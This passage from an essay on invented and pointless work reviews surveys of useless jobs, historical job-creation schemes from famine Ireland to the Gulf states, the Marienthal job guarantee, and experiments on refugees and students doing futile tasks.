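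His prediction about student debt also failed. Among British workers under 30, 14.6% of non-graduates rarely or never felt useful, compared with 7.2% of graduates.

The evidence on occupations is more mixed. Soffia and colleagues found that the shares of workers who considered their jobs useless were highest among labourers in mining, construction, manufacturing and transport (15.2%) and assemblers (11.8%). The share was 9.7% among refuse and other elementary workers, a group that includes some of Graeber's main examples of useful workers. It was only 1.9% among business and administration professionals and 1.3% among legal professionals. No occupation came close to a majority.

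Among workers whose jobs were equally routine, gave them equal freedom and were equally well managed, Walo found that people in sales and in business and finance were more than twice as likely as others to think their jobs socially useless. Managers were 1.9 times as likely and office assistants 1.6 times. Lawyers, whom Graeber had singled out, were no more likely than others.

These two sets of results are compatible. Labourers and assemblers often do repetitive work under close supervision, which can make even a necessary job feel useless. After Walo accounted for these conditions, sales and finance workers were still more likely to call their jobs useless, which seems to be because of the work itself. In Dur and van Lent's raw figures, more than 14% of finance managers and of sales, marketing and public relations professionals called their jobs useless to society, as did close to 14% of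 assemblers and machine operators. Graeber was therefore partly right about sales and finance, where contests between firms are common, but wrong that manual workers nearly always know their work is useful.

Soffia and colleagues think bad management explains the feeling of having a useless job better than the job's content does. In their data, workers were more likely to feel useful if their boss respected them, they could apply their own ideas and they had enough time to do the job. But the causation could run the other way. A box ticker has few ideas to apply, and a boss who privately knows a post is unnecessary may show its holder less respect. Walo's view that both management and job content matter is more plausible.

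The prediction that useless work harms workers held up best. On a wellbeing scale from 0 to 100, British workers who rarely or never felt useful scored 49, compared with 65 for the rest. Dur and van Lent found that 77% of workers consider it important to have a job that is useful to society. Among them, holding a useless job was associated with a drop in job satisfaction about as large as that from lacking job security, after allowing for pay and other features of the job. The drop was about half as large among workers who did not consider usefulness important. Higher pay did not seem to compensate people for useless work. Each worker answered only once, so unhappy people may simply judge their jobs more harshly. But the smaller drop among workers who cared less about usefulness suggests that the uselessness itself causes some of the harm.

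Yet people often stay. In the 2015 YouGov poll, 53% of those who thought their job made no meaningful contribution said they were unlikely to change jobs within a year.

### Pointless tasks and unplanned jobs

Most people's jobs contain some pointless tasks, and AI may take over many of them. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 American workers to rate 171 computer-based tasks from their own occupations on five statements drawn from Graeber, such as "The task feels pointless". One nurse rated interpreting diagnostic tests as highly purposeful and recording vital signs as less so. The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it. A rise of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with a rise of 0.39 points in this wish, on a five-point scale. Workers also thought AI would need less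 human help with such tasks.

That example also shows that a task with a low rating can still be necessary, since other staff need the record. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (Ghia and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about paperwork that keeps an organisation accountable, and suggests that AI could do it while people get on with work they find meaningful. That may not happen, because the paper also summarises earlier research in which the tasks AI is best placed to affect are often ones that people associate with creativity and freedom. Even so, workers' preferences are clear enough, and they are bad news for the town, because the permit-checker would probably choose to give the permits to AI first.

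Organisations can evidently create unneeded jobs without a government planning them, and some of those jobs would survive automation. If software wrote both soft-drink companies' advertisements, each might still want a human team to outdo the other's. But surveys suggest that this process creates too few jobs to replace ordinary employment, and it distributes them badly. Parkinson's officials hire people who are useful to them as subordinates, and unions protect their own members, so a kerb-mender with no office experience and no union may get nothing. A town that wanted a job for everyone would have to create most of the jobs deliberately.

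## Jobs created by governments, from famine roads to the Gulf states

Governments have often deliberately created jobs, nearly always because people had lost their livelihoods. In the imagined town, nobody needs the wage. The Gulf monarchies come closest to that situation, because oil revenue pays for their citizens' jobs as machines would pay for the town's. The older schemes responded to hunger or slumps, but their organisers also had to decide what the workers should produce, who could join and how much to pay.

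### Ireland: work as a test of need

In 1846 the Irish potato crop failed for the second year running, and about three million people had little else to eat. The British government, which then ruled Ireland, made public works its main form of relief. Ministers wanted to keep people alive without supporting anyone who could manage alone. Officials could not investigate hundreds of thousands of families, so they used the work as a test, assuming that only people in real need would break stones through the winter for very little money.

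The works employed about 114,000 people in October 1846 and more than 700,000 in March 1847. The Treasury wanted the workers to earn less than farm labourers, so that nobody would leave a farm to join. A typical day's pay was between eight pence and a shilling, and food prices rose steeply that winter. Officials paid most people by the amount of work they did, so the hungriest, who worked slowest, earned the least, and those who became too ill to work earned nothing.

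The works produced little of value. The government favoured projects that would not benefit any one owner, usually roads, to stop landlords from improving their own estates with public money. Gangs levelled hills, built roads that led nowhere, and left other roads torn up when the money stopped.

In the spring of 1847 the government ended the works and opened soup kitchens, which fed about three million people a day at their peak that July. The kitchens cost little more than a third as much as the works, and people too weak to dig could use them. The government closed them that autumn, and the famine eventually killed about a million people. The works were a poor way of getting food to the hungry because people had to prove their need through labour that the neediest were least able to do.

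### Paris: a promise of work

In February 1848 a revolution overthrew the French king, and within days the new government promised work to every citizen. It opened the National Workshops in Paris partly to fulfil this promise and partly to keep unemployed men off the streets. The socialist Louis Blanc had campaigned for workshops that workers would run themselves, but the minister in charge opposed his ideas and set up something closer to poor relief.

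A man received two francs for a day's work, roughly half what male workers in Paris had typically earned before the slump, and one franc for a day without work. Enrolment passed 100,000 by June, in a city of about a million. The organisers never found enough work for that many. Jewellers and cabinetmakers shovelled earth on the Champ de Mars, planted trees and mended roads, and by the end most men worked only a day or two a week.

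The government funded its budget with a heavy surcharge on direct taxes. This angered farmers, many of whom blamed the Paris workshops for it. A more conservative assembly took office in May. On 21 June the government ordered the younger men in the workshops to join the army and told the others to prepare to leave for works in the provinces. Barricades went up two days later. The army crushed the uprising in four days, and thousands of people died.

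The workshops may have kept the political calm for four months, one of the externalities that Korinek and Juelfs mention, but they also gathered 100,000 men with a shared grievance and organised them into squads and companies. The men who rose were defending an income and a promise. Their rising does not show that they valued the work, since most of them had hardly any.

### The New Deal

When Franklin Roosevelt became president in 1933, about a quarter of American workers had no job. His New Deal included several employment schemes that differed in whom they accepted and how they paid.

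The Civil Works Administration, set up that November to get people through the winter, employed 4.23 million people at its peak. About half came from the relief rolls, and the rest only had to be unemployed. It paid ordinary wages instead of relief, and its workers built or improved tens of thousands of schools and about 250,000 miles of road. Roosevelt closed it the following spring because it was expensive and he worried about corruption and about people coming to rely on it.

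Reviewers see the Works Progress Administration (WPA), which ran from 1935 to 1943, as the model for Vonnegut's road gangs. The WPA employed about 8.5 million people over its lifetime and more than three million at its peak in 1938. It generally took one person from each needy household and at first paid a monthly "security wage", higher than relief but lower than ordinary pay. It ended when the war economy needed the workers.

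Critics accused these schemes of "boondoggling", or wasting public money on pointless activity. The word became famous in 1935, shortly before the WPA began, when a craft teacher told an inquiry into relief spending in New York that he taught people to make "boondoggles", small useful objects made from rope and leather. Newspapers took up the word, and it became associated with the WPA.

Most of what the WPA produced was useful. Its workers built LaGuardia Airport in New York and thousands of parks, bridges and public buildings, many of which are still in use. But the number of workers was often artificially high, because the agency spent most of its money on wages and favoured projects that needed many workers and little machinery. A contractor with more equipment could have built the same road with fewer people. Critics who accused the WPA of boondoggling confused two complaints, that its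 products were worthless and that it used too many people to make them. The second complaint was often fair, but it mattered less in the 1930s, because most of the extra workers would otherwise have been idle.

### The Civilian Conservation Corps

The Civilian Conservation Corps (CCC) took unmarried young men, mostly from families on relief, and housed them in camps run by the army. Between 1933 and 1942 it enrolled roughly three million, who planted about three billion trees, fought fires and built paths in parks. The men volunteered for the work. They received food, lodging and $30 a month, and usually had to send about $25 of that home.

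Aizer, Early and colleagues (2024), in *The Lifetime Impacts of the New Deal's Youth Employment Program*, traced these men through census, army enlistment, social security and death records. They compared men who served longer with men who served less time, and used several methods to allow for the possibility that healthier or more determined men stayed longer. According to NBER's *Long-Term Benefits of Experience in a Youth Employment Program* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, just under ten months in the corps raised lifetime earnings by 4.6%. Chan and colleagues report that service also made the men slightly taller and lengthened their lives by about a year.

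Yet the corps did not improve the men's employment or wages in the short run, so an evaluator who checked a year or two after they left would have concluded that it had failed. The study also reports similar results from a randomised trial of the Job Corps, a modern American programme for disadvantaged young people.

The increase in height suggests that part of the benefit came from regular meals and medical care rather than from the work. The study cannot separate the effects of the work from those of the food, the discipline or the chance to leave home. The results are clearer evidence for giving poor teenagers a good start in life than for inventing jobs, and they may not apply to well-fed adults in the automated town.

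### Keynes's buried banknotes

Keynes made the best-known defence of useless work in the same decade. In *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he imagined the Treasury filling old bottles with banknotes, burying them in disused coal mines under town rubbish and leaving private firms to dig them up. He argued that this would reduce unemployment and probably make the country richer.

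Suppose the diggers earn £100 between them and people spend 60% of any extra income. The diggers spend £60 on bread and boots, and the bakers and bootmakers who receive it spend £36, and so on:

$$100 + 60 + 36 + \dots = \frac{100}{1 - 0.6} = 250$$

The first £100 pays for digging, which makes nothing useful. The other £150 pays for goods that people want and that idle workers can now make. Keynes called the ratio of total income to the original spending the multiplier, which is 2.5 here.

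Keynes meant his example of buried banknotes to mock politicians who rejected useful public works as wasteful but saw nothing odd in gold mining, which also consists of digging up money. He wrote that it would be more sensible to build houses, which would start the same chain of spending and also provide housing.

Keynes's argument works only if there are idle workers and people who need the goods those workers could make. In the town, machines can already fill the shops, so the permit-checker's spending puts hardly anyone else to work. That removes the £150 of extra goods, which was the whole economic case for the useless digging. The only remaining reason to bury the bottles would be that digging is good for the diggers, which Keynes did not claim.

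### A job guarantee in Marienthal

The most careful evaluation of a modern scheme comes from Marienthal, the Austrian village, now part of Gramatneusiedl, whose unemployed residents Jahoda and her colleagues studied in the 1930s. From October 2020 to March 2024, Lower Austria's public employment service ran a job guarantee there, promising a paid job to every resident who had been unemployed for at least nine months and wanted one.

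Participants began with about eight weeks of training. They then took either a subsidised job with an ordinary employer or, more often, a job in a new social enterprise. The pay was at least the minimum agreed between unions and employers, about €1,500 a month for full-time work in 2020, when the average wage in the municipality was €3,308. Organisers adapted the hours and duties to people's health and family responsibilities. The training was compulsory for people on benefits, but anyone could refuse the job itself without penalty, though nobody did.

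Kasy and Lehner (2025), in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, evaluated the pilot, which they had helped to design, with three comparisons.

1. They sorted the 62 original participants into 31 pairs of similar people and randomly chose one of each pair to start work four months earlier. In February 2021 they compared those who had started with those still waiting.
2. They compared the whole municipality with a "synthetic" one, a weighted average of similar places whose unemployment had followed the same path over the previous ten years.
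3. They compared participants with 71 long-term unemployed people in three nearby municipalities that had no guarantee.

The first comparison is the most reliable, because people were randomly chosen to start first. The group that had started had an average income of €1,280 a month, against €888 for the group still waiting. Its wellbeing score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.73 against 0.58. On an index of what work provides, which combines Jahoda's five latent functions with freedom from financial strain, it scored 0.68 against 0.57. The two groups hardly differed in anxiety and depression. Not everyone in the first group was working yet, so the effect of having a job was probably larger, perhaps double. But only about twenty people in each group completed the survey, so the estimates are imprecise.

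The jobs came with more money, which raises the old argument between Jahoda and Fryer about whether income or the other functions of work matter more. The index is a simple average of six scores, and the score for financial strain rose the most, accounting for nearly a third of the total increase. Social recognition and activity also rose clearly. The increases in purpose, social contact and time structure were smaller and could have been due to chance.

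In early 2021 the participants who were working had almost €400 a month more than unemployed people in the nearby municipalities. A year later, when both groups of participants had been able to start work, the income gap had shrunk to about €136, but the gap in the index was as large as before. The size of the payment therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Security may be part of it, as Fryer would expect, since participants still felt much more secure about money. The study cannot settle the question, because it had no group that received the same guaranteed income without a job.

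Participants' sense of their social status also rose before they started work. In February 2021 the group still waiting in Gramatneusiedl scored 0.61 for social status, the same as those already working, while unemployed people in the other municipalities scored 0.50. The waiting group had begun training and knew that a job was coming. This resembles the improvement in unemployed people who reach pension age. This evidence is weaker, because only about a third of the people the researchers approached in the other municipalities answered the survey, compared with about three quarters in Gramatneusiedl.

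### Did the guarantee put people off looking for work?

A guaranteed job might make unemployed people less willing to look for an ordinary one. Kasy and Lehner use a model in which people search until a little more effort would cost them as much as it is worth:

$$c'(\lambda) = V_e - V_u$$

Here *λ* is the rate at which a person finds ordinary jobs, which rises with effort, and *c*′ is the marginal cost of raising it. *V_e* is the value of having an ordinary job and *V_u* the value of being unemployed. As the ninth month approaches, *V_u* rises towards the value of the guaranteed job. In the model, people therefore search less, and they stop searching before the ninth month if the guaranteed job is better than an ordinary one.

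In Gramatneusiedl, by contrast, people who had been unemployed for less than nine months found work faster than those in the comparison municipalities. Short-term unemployment did not rise, and long-term unemployment fell to below 1% of the working-age population. The guaranteed jobs probably did not tempt people to wait for them, because they paid the minimum and came only after nine months without work. The model's prediction applies to better-paid guaranteed jobs, such as those in the Gulf states.

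Over the three and a half years, participants were employed for an average of 771 days, compared with 216 for similar people elsewhere. Subsidised jobs accounted for more than nine tenths of the difference, although ordinary employment also rose from 169 to 198 days.

A larger scheme did more to get people back into ordinary work. It offered up to two years of fully subsidised employment to long-term unemployed people aged 50 and over. *Reintegrating Older Long-Term Unemployed Workers* (2025) compares people on either side of the age limit and finds that taking part raised ordinary employment by 43 percentage points two years after the scheme ended. Most of the gain came from people moving to new firms and industries. The scheme had no measurable short-run effect on health.

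### What the Marienthal workers made

Quinz (2026) reports in *Schauplatz Marienthal* that participants renovated flats, built benches for the football club, restored old furniture, looked after the cemetery and put the village's historical photographs online. Kasy and Lehner told Shepherd, in *Ask the Expert*, that the idea was "not to dig holes and fill them again". Most of these jobs were not artificial by the definition used here, because somebody wanted the result and the municipality could not afford to buy it at the usual price.

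The organisers had trouble finding such jobs, because the rules forbade the enterprise from competing with local businesses. Participants who wanted to open a bakery, a bicycle repair shop or a second-hand shop could not. The municipality rejected a cycle path because of the cost and because several authorities would have had to agree. The remaining work was mostly manual, which disappointed participants with higher qualifications.

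Participants judged the jobs largely by whether other people valued the results. They had dismissed gardening as pulling weeds, but came to like it once villagers noticed and praised their work. The textile workshop never recovered from its early reputation as a place for handicrafts, and the people who worked there were unhappy with the whole project. Most were women, often older, whose health ruled out the other jobs. Participants also preferred paid orders to the work they did for the municipality free of charge. By the last year the enterprise had more orders than it could fill, which participants took as evidence that the village needed them.

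Quinz and Flecker questioned participants several times over two years and found positive changes overall, though people wanted different things from the scheme. Some had health problems and had given up hope of stable work, some wanted a route back to an ordinary job, and some were close to retirement and wanted to spend their last working years on something they enjoyed.

The scheme ended in March 2024. Kasy and Lehner told Shepherd that by then about a third of participants had found outside employers, a third still worked in the programme, and a third had retired or were too ill to work. Lehner (2025) writes in *Ist die Jobgarantie die richtige Antwort auf Langzeitarbeitslosigkeit?* that a plan to extend the guarantee across Lower Austria failed after a state election brought the far-right Freedom Party into government, and that those still in the programme lost their jobs. Quinz reports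 that some of them became unemployed again.

In the 2025 draft of the evaluation, the rise in participants' incomes fully matched the extra public spending. *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2026), the version a journal accepted the following year, estimates a cost of €237 a month per participant and a rise in income of €102. The case for the scheme therefore depends on its other benefits being worth at least €135 a month per participant, which is plausible given the gains in wellbeing.

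### The Gulf states: jobs paid for by oil

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Bahrain and Oman earn much of their public revenue from oil and gas. Their governments share some of it with citizens through free services, cheap energy and government jobs. Chan and colleagues report that in 2001 most of these states employed more than 60% of their working citizens in the public sector, and the Emirates employed about 90%. Foreign workers, who usually cannot become citizens, do most of the other work. In Qatar and the Emirates, they and their families make up nearly nine tenths of the population.

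The Gulf states closely resemble the automated town. Citizens' salaries come from a source of wealth that needs little of their labour, and other people do most of the necessary work, as machines would in the town. The governments could have sent everyone a cheque instead, but jobs also gave citizens a respectable position and tied educated people to the state. The output of these jobs varies a great deal, since the public sector includes teachers and doctors as well as officials with little to do, and nobody has counted how many posts the states could do without.

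Government jobs pay more than private ones, are more secure and have lighter workloads. Public employees in Arab countries report being happier and more satisfied with their lives than private employees. Chan and colleagues warn that the pay and benefits may inflate this result. It also compares public employees with people in worse jobs. The town's voters would need to know whether citizens are happier with an undemanding job than with the same money and no job. The result is still hard to reconcile with the idea that light, state-funded work makes people miserable.

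Public jobs of this kind make private ones less attractive. Economists call the lowest wage at which a person would accept a job the reservation wage. Suppose a graduate with a thirty-year career ahead can expect a government post paying 3,000 a month after waiting three years, and can live with family in the meantime. Over the career the post pays as much as a private job at 2,700 a month that starts at once:

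$$\frac{27 \times 3{,}000}{30} = 2{,}700$$

If taking a private job means losing a place in the queue, the graduate should turn down anything below 2,700, or below a higher figure if the private job has longer hours. An employer who can hire a foreign worker for 1,000 will not offer that much. Many young citizens have therefore waited for public posts, and Chan and colleagues attribute much of the region's historically high youth unemployment to this choice. The wait can last years, at an age when people would otherwise be learning a trade.

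### Quotas and phantom jobs

As populations grew, governments could not hire everyone, so they pressed private firms to employ citizens. In 2011 Saudi Arabia introduced Nitaqat, a system that grades firms by the share of Saudis on their staff and restricts visas for foreign workers at firms with poor grades. Since 2022 the Emirates have required larger private firms to increase the share of citizens in their skilled jobs every year or pay a penalty.

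Some firms responded by putting citizens on the payroll who did no work. If losing its visas would cost a firm 5,000 a month, it gains by paying a citizen 1,500 to stay at home, and the citizen can collect the money while waiting for a government post. The Emirati authorities have penalised more than a thousand companies for fictitious hires. Such a job works like a small basic income paid by the firm instead of the state, and it provides none of the structure, activity or company that are supposed to justify artificial work.

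Korinek and Juelfs expected companies under a hiring quota to make the jobs enjoyable. The Gulf experience suggests that some would instead hire people only on paper. An inspector can check whether a contract exists much more easily than whether its holder does any work. Companies would be more tempted to do this in an economy where machines do everything, because an employee who came to work would be no more useful to them than one who stayed home, and would need a workspace.

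### Reforms since 2014

The price of oil fell from over $100 a barrel in mid-2014 to under $30 in January 2016, and the Gulf governments began to spend less on their citizens. Saudi Arabia announced Vision 2030, a plan to reduce its dependence on oil and move citizens into private-sector jobs. In 2016 it cut public employees' bonuses and allowances, but restored them the following year after complaints. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates introduced a sales tax in 2018, and Saudi Arabia tripled the rate two years later. It also raised the fees for employing foreigners and lifted restrictions on women, many of whom took paid work.

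Saudi unemployment fell from nearly 13% of citizens in the labour force in 2018 to about 7% at the end of 2024, and many more Saudis now work for private firms. Quotas explain some of this growth in private employment, and an unknown number of the new jobs are phantom ones. Kuwait has changed much less, and around four fifths of its working citizens still have government jobs. These states reformed because the income that paid for the jobs had fallen, not because citizens had tired of easy jobs. Even with less income, they found it difficult to cut public pay.

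### Usefulness, choice and pay

| Scheme | Product | Entry | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1846–47 | Mostly roads, many of them useless | Free in theory, but the alternative was hunger | Piece rates below farm wages |
| Paris, 1848 | A little earth-moving and tree-planting | Voluntary, in a slump | Relief, at about half a normal wage, or less on idle days |
| Civil Works Administration, 1933–34 | Useful roads and schools | Voluntary, half from the relief rolls | Ordinary wages |
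| WPA, 1935–43 | Useful, but with more workers than necessary | Usually one person from each needy household | Between relief and a wage |
| CCC, 1933–42 | Forests and parks | Voluntary, for poor young men | Board, lodging and an allowance, mostly sent home |
| Marienthal, 2020–24 | Useful local services | Voluntary after compulsory training | Minimum wage |
| Gulf states | Mixed, with more staff than necessary | Voluntary, with queues | Wages above private pay |

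People's freedom to refuse these jobs depended more on their alternatives than on the rules. Nobody forced Irish labourers to break stones, but those who refused could starve. In Gramatneusiedl people could have stayed on benefits of nearly €900 a month, so their unanimous acceptance is better evidence of what they wanted, though refusing also meant staying unemployed in a country that expects people to work. Lehner cites a representative survey in which unemployed people supported both a job guarantee and a basic income, but clearly preferred the guarantee. A resident of the automated town with a comfortable income would be freer to refuse than any of these people.

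None of these governments solved the problem of what to pay. Low pay keeps out people who could manage without the job, but it leaves those who take it poor and marks the work as relief. High pay raises the job's status but attracts more people than the state can employ, so people have to queue for posts. The Marienthal pilot limited both problems by paying the minimum wage and admitting only the long-term unemployed. That solution would not work in a town where hardly anyone has an ordinary job, because nearly everyone would qualify.

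The town would have the most trouble making the jobs useful. Businesses usually already do the work that people will pay for, so a government that doesn't want to ruin them has to find work that nobody else is doing. The Irish roads were a bad result of a similar rule. Gramatneusiedl did much better, but it had to find work for only about a hundred people, around 2% of its labour force, and it still turned away the baker and the bicycle mechanic. A town full of machines would have few such jobs left, since a machine could also tend the cemetery and restore the furniture. The council could keep the machines out of some of these jobs, which would be simulated scarcity, or it could pay people to do what the machines had already done.

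## Does invented work satisfy the people who do it?

The Marienthal participants who looked after the village gardens came to like weeding once people praised it, but the villagers did want tidy flower beds. If the town paid people to repeat work that machines had already done, nobody would want the result. The closest test of whether a made-up job still benefits the person doing it took place in refugee camps in Bangladesh, where economists invented a job for the purpose.

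### An invented job in a refugee camp

Around 780,000 Rohingya, a persecuted minority from Myanmar, fled to Bangladesh in the second half of 2017. They cannot legally hold formal jobs there, and checkpoints around the camps make it risky to look for informal work outside. In *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, Hussam, Kelley and colleagues (2022) studied 745 people aged 18 to 45 in three of the camps. Only 11% had worked in the previous month, and 78% had symptoms of depression on a standard questionnaire. Refugees often asked the researchers for *haather kaaj*, literally a way to keep their hands occupied.

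The researchers chose five people in each of 149 blocks of the camps and randomly assigned the blocks to one of three groups for eight weeks. In 33 blocks, people received 50 taka (about $0.60) a week for answering a five-minute survey. In another 33, they received 450 taka a week for the same survey. In the remaining 83, they were offered a job at 150 taka a day for an average of three days a week, or about 450 taka a week. This was enough to at least double what a refugee could normally consume in a week.

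The job was to record what the neighbours were doing. Four times each working day, workers walked around their block and tallied the activities of fifteen people of their own sex on a sheet of pictures showing people napping, queuing for rations or sitting at a tea stall. This took about two and a half hours a day. Staff checked the sheets for signs of copying and could withhold a week's pay after three bad weeks in a row. Everyone who was offered the job took it, and at least 98% completed their work each week.

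The economists were more interested in the workers than in the tallies, so this was an invented job. But they told the workers that aid organisations needed accurate data on how refugees spent their time, to understand their lives better and provide services. They gave this explanation because most jobs in the camps, such as building latrines or helping in children's centres, visibly serve the community. A Rohingya worker therefore had good reason to believe that the tallying was useful, whereas the permit-checker knows that a program has already checked the permits.

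The table shows how much better people did with the job, or with only the cash, than people who received 50 taka. The first row is an index that combines seven measures, including the four below it. The other rows are in standard deviations.

| Measure | Job | Cash only |
|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing index | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| Less severe depression | 0.24 | 0.01 |
| Life satisfaction | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Self-worth | 0.14 | −0.09 |
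| Sense of stability | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Memory and arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.07 |

Chance could easily explain the 0.06 but almost certainly not the 0.21. Eight weeks of tallying reduced the severity of depression by 0.24 standard deviations, compared with 0.15 for a year of weekly counselling for Rohingya mothers in the same camps.

The experiment separates the effects of wages and work, which the villagers of Marienthal lost together in the 1930s. Money alone did much less for people than the same money with a job, as Jahoda would have expected. People with jobs also felt more stable than those who received only cash, although both the jobs and the payments lasted just eight weeks. This weakens a reply Fryer could make, that such a short payment gives nobody the security to plan.

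Life satisfaction is the exception, because the cash raised it nearly as much as the job did. In rich countries, by contrast, unemployment harms life satisfaction more than other aspects of wellbeing. One possible explanation for the difference is that hardly anyone in the camps had a job, so being without one broke no social norm. In that case, the Rohingya workers gained something other than relief from shame.

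### Working for nothing

After the eight weeks, the researchers offered the workers one more week of work, told them it would be the last, and asked for the lowest wage they would accept. A random draw then set the wage, so nobody could gain by naming a figure higher than their real minimum.

About 70% of the workers were willing to do the extra week without pay. The researchers then offered these people money to answer a short survey instead. Even when the survey paid 200 taka, about as much as the average refugee had in savings at the start, 55% of all the workers preferred to work unpaid.

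Other published figures for this result differ. Innovations for Poverty Action's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps* gives 77%, but that is a share of the people who had already agreed to work for nothing, so it comes to a little over half of all workers. Hussam and colleagues report in the abstract of the published article that 66% would give up cash payments to keep working for free. This is between 70% and 55%, so it probably counts everyone who turned down some payment, including people who would have accepted 200 taka.

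Nearly everyone who wanted the extra week then did the work, so they meant it. In the terms of Korinek and Juelfs's model, most of these workers got more from the job itself than they lost in free time. But one week is a small commitment, and free time in the camps was worth little, since people typically spent two to three hours a day sitting idle.

### Why the tallying helped

Hussam and colleagues could not vary each feature of the job separately, so their evidence on why it helped is weaker than their evidence that it did. They found most support for the explanation that the job made people feel more valuable to their families. They asked people to rate themselves on a scale where the family member who contributed most was a ten. People with the job rated themselves 0.17 standard deviations higher than people who only received the cash.

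This difference came almost entirely from men. Men with the job ranked themselves higher than men in the comparison group, and men with the cash ranked themselves slightly lower. Women with either the job or the cash ranked themselves a little higher than women in the comparison group. The researchers suggest that men, the traditional breadwinners in this community, may have seen the cash as a handout, although everyone had been told it was payment for the surveys. Having a job, and not just the money, also clearly improved men's overall wellbeing. The gain for women was smaller and could have been due to chance.

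The permit-checker's family might not feel the same way. The Rohingya men were providing money their families badly needed, whereas every household in the town already has enough. An artificial job cannot meet the need if what matters is earning something the family needs, but it might do almost as well as a real job if what matters is going out to work as adults are expected to.

Doing the work also mattered, not just having the title. Workers reported more stress, and wellbeing about 0.1 standard deviations lower, for each extra day since they last worked. This suggests that the phantom jobs in the Gulf, where people collect a salary and stay at home, would do little for wellbeing.

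Other explanations had less support. Workers who received a calendar with all their working days marked in advance did no better than those who learned their schedule week by week, although both had more structure than people without a job. Workers had more conversations, but most of the extra ones were on days off. People who had been the most idle beforehand gained no more than others. Feeling more valuable to their community, which should capture a sense of serving the other refugees, also didn't seem to matter much.

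Every worker in that last experiment heard the same account of what the tallies were for, so the result doesn't show how they would have felt without it, or whether the town can ignore the usefulness of its jobs. People may need a reason for their work even if they take little pride in it. The students in Hsee and colleagues' study were reluctant to move without a reason, but the offer of a different kind of chocolate was enough.

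Hussam and colleagues also point out that the refugees could have organised something like the tallying themselves but had not. They conclude that working for an employer gives a task value it would not otherwise have. This is the best evidence supporting the town's voters, who doubt that people with free time will find their own substitute for a job. The evidence is weaker for people with money, gardens and the freedom to travel than for refugees who could not leave.

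The researchers describe the study as a proof of concept and advise against applying its results to other places or kinds of work. The job was part-time, clerical and public, and the employer was kind. The World Bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment* adds that the work was lighter and closer to home than typical public works in poor countries, which often involve mending roads or dams. The job lasted only two months, and the workers had recently survived a campaign of mass killing. An invented job would probably do less for people whose lives were already going well.

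### Work that somebody undoes

Other researchers have varied how futile a task seems and kept everything else the same. *Man's search for meaning* (Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, 2008) reports two experiments. In one, forty male Harvard students built Lego figures of forty pieces each. They earned $2.00 for the first figure and 11 cents less for each one after that, and could stop whenever they liked. For half of them, the finished figures piled up on the desk. For the other half, the experimenter took each figure apart while the student built the next, then handed back the same pieces. The researchers named this condition after Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a boulder uphill forever.

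In the other experiment, 104 students at MIT searched sheets of random letters for pairs of the letter *s*. They earned 55 cents for the first sheet, and the pay fell by five cents with each further sheet. Some wrote their names on their sheets, which the experimenter looked over and filed. Others handed in unnamed sheets, which the experimenter put on a pile without looking. For the rest, the experimenter put each sheet straight into a shredder.

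| Task | What happened to the work | Average number completed | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lego figures | Stayed on the desk | 10.6 | $14.40 |
| Lego figures | Taken apart | 7.2 | $11.52 |
| Letter sheets | Examined and filed | 9.03 | $3.01 |
| Letter sheets | Left unread on a pile | 6.77 | $2.60 |
| Letter sheets | Shredded | 6.34 | $2.42 |

Since the pay kept falling, the point at which students stopped shows how much they needed to be paid to continue. The median student stopped at $1.01 when the finished figures stayed on the desk and at $1.40 when they were taken apart. Seeing the figures stay intact was therefore worth about 39 cents a figure, and possibly more, because the median student in the first group had built more figures by the time they stopped and was presumably more tired of them.

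The students in the Sisyphus condition still built seven figures each. People will do visibly pointless work if the pay is good enough, as the Gulf states also show, but they want more money for it. Pointlessness also seemed to make the more able students less interested. Students who built the first figure quickly went on to build more than slower students when the figures stayed on the desk, but speed made no clear difference to how many they built when the figures were taken apart.

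The letter-sheet results suggest that recognition matters more than what happens to the product. Shredding the work in front of people reduced their output only slightly more than ignoring it, and the difference could be due to chance. Output was much higher when someone looked at the sheets, and almost half the students in that group continued until the pay reached zero. An attentive supervisor might therefore make the permit-checker's day more bearable, even if the permits then went into a cupboard. Chan and colleagues report that older volunteers also benefit more when they feel appreciated.

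These were small experiments with students at two elite universities. In 2021 a journal retracted an unrelated paper that Ariely co-wrote because it contained fabricated data, though he denies fabricating it. But a much larger experiment by other researchers supports the conclusion of the small ones.

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired about 2,500 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to label medical images. They told one group that it was marking tumour cells to help medical researchers. They told the other two groups nothing about the purpose, but told one of them that its work would be thrown away.

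People who thought they were helping researchers labelled more images than people who knew nothing about the work's purpose, and labelled them about as well. Those who expected their work to be thrown away labelled as many images as the people who knew nothing, but less carefully. If the permit-checker reacts in the same way, they will keep coming to work but check the permits less carefully. That would not harm the permits, but the permit-checker might lose some of the mental exercise that is one of the better reasons for having the job.

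All three experiments were short and measured how much work people did, not how they felt about it. People can also behave differently in such settings than in ordinary work. Adamo and Cantarella (2026), in *Work that Counts, and Work that Doesn't*, paid workers on another online platform to count emojis, and found that they responded very differently to wage changes there than in their real work. The experiments are therefore good evidence that pointlessness puts people off, but they don't reliably show how much it would do so over a career.

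### Companies that sell nothing

Thousands of people in Europe already spend their days in practice firms, which are training companies that run like real businesses but have no goods. Everyone involved knows the business isn't real. Trainees take orders for products that don't exist, such as office chairs, invoice customers in imaginary money and chase late payers. Their customers and suppliers are other practice firms, and a central office in each country acts as the bank and the tax authority. Many trainees are unemployed people who spend a few months there while they look for work. Others, especially in Austria, are students at commercial schools.

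In 2015 the *New York Times* reported on a practice firm in Lille that sold imaginary furniture. One trainee, a former secretary who had been out of work for about two years, got up early every weekday and dressed for the office. She said that a long job search makes people question their abilities. A practice firm gives someone in her position a real routine and real colleagues again.

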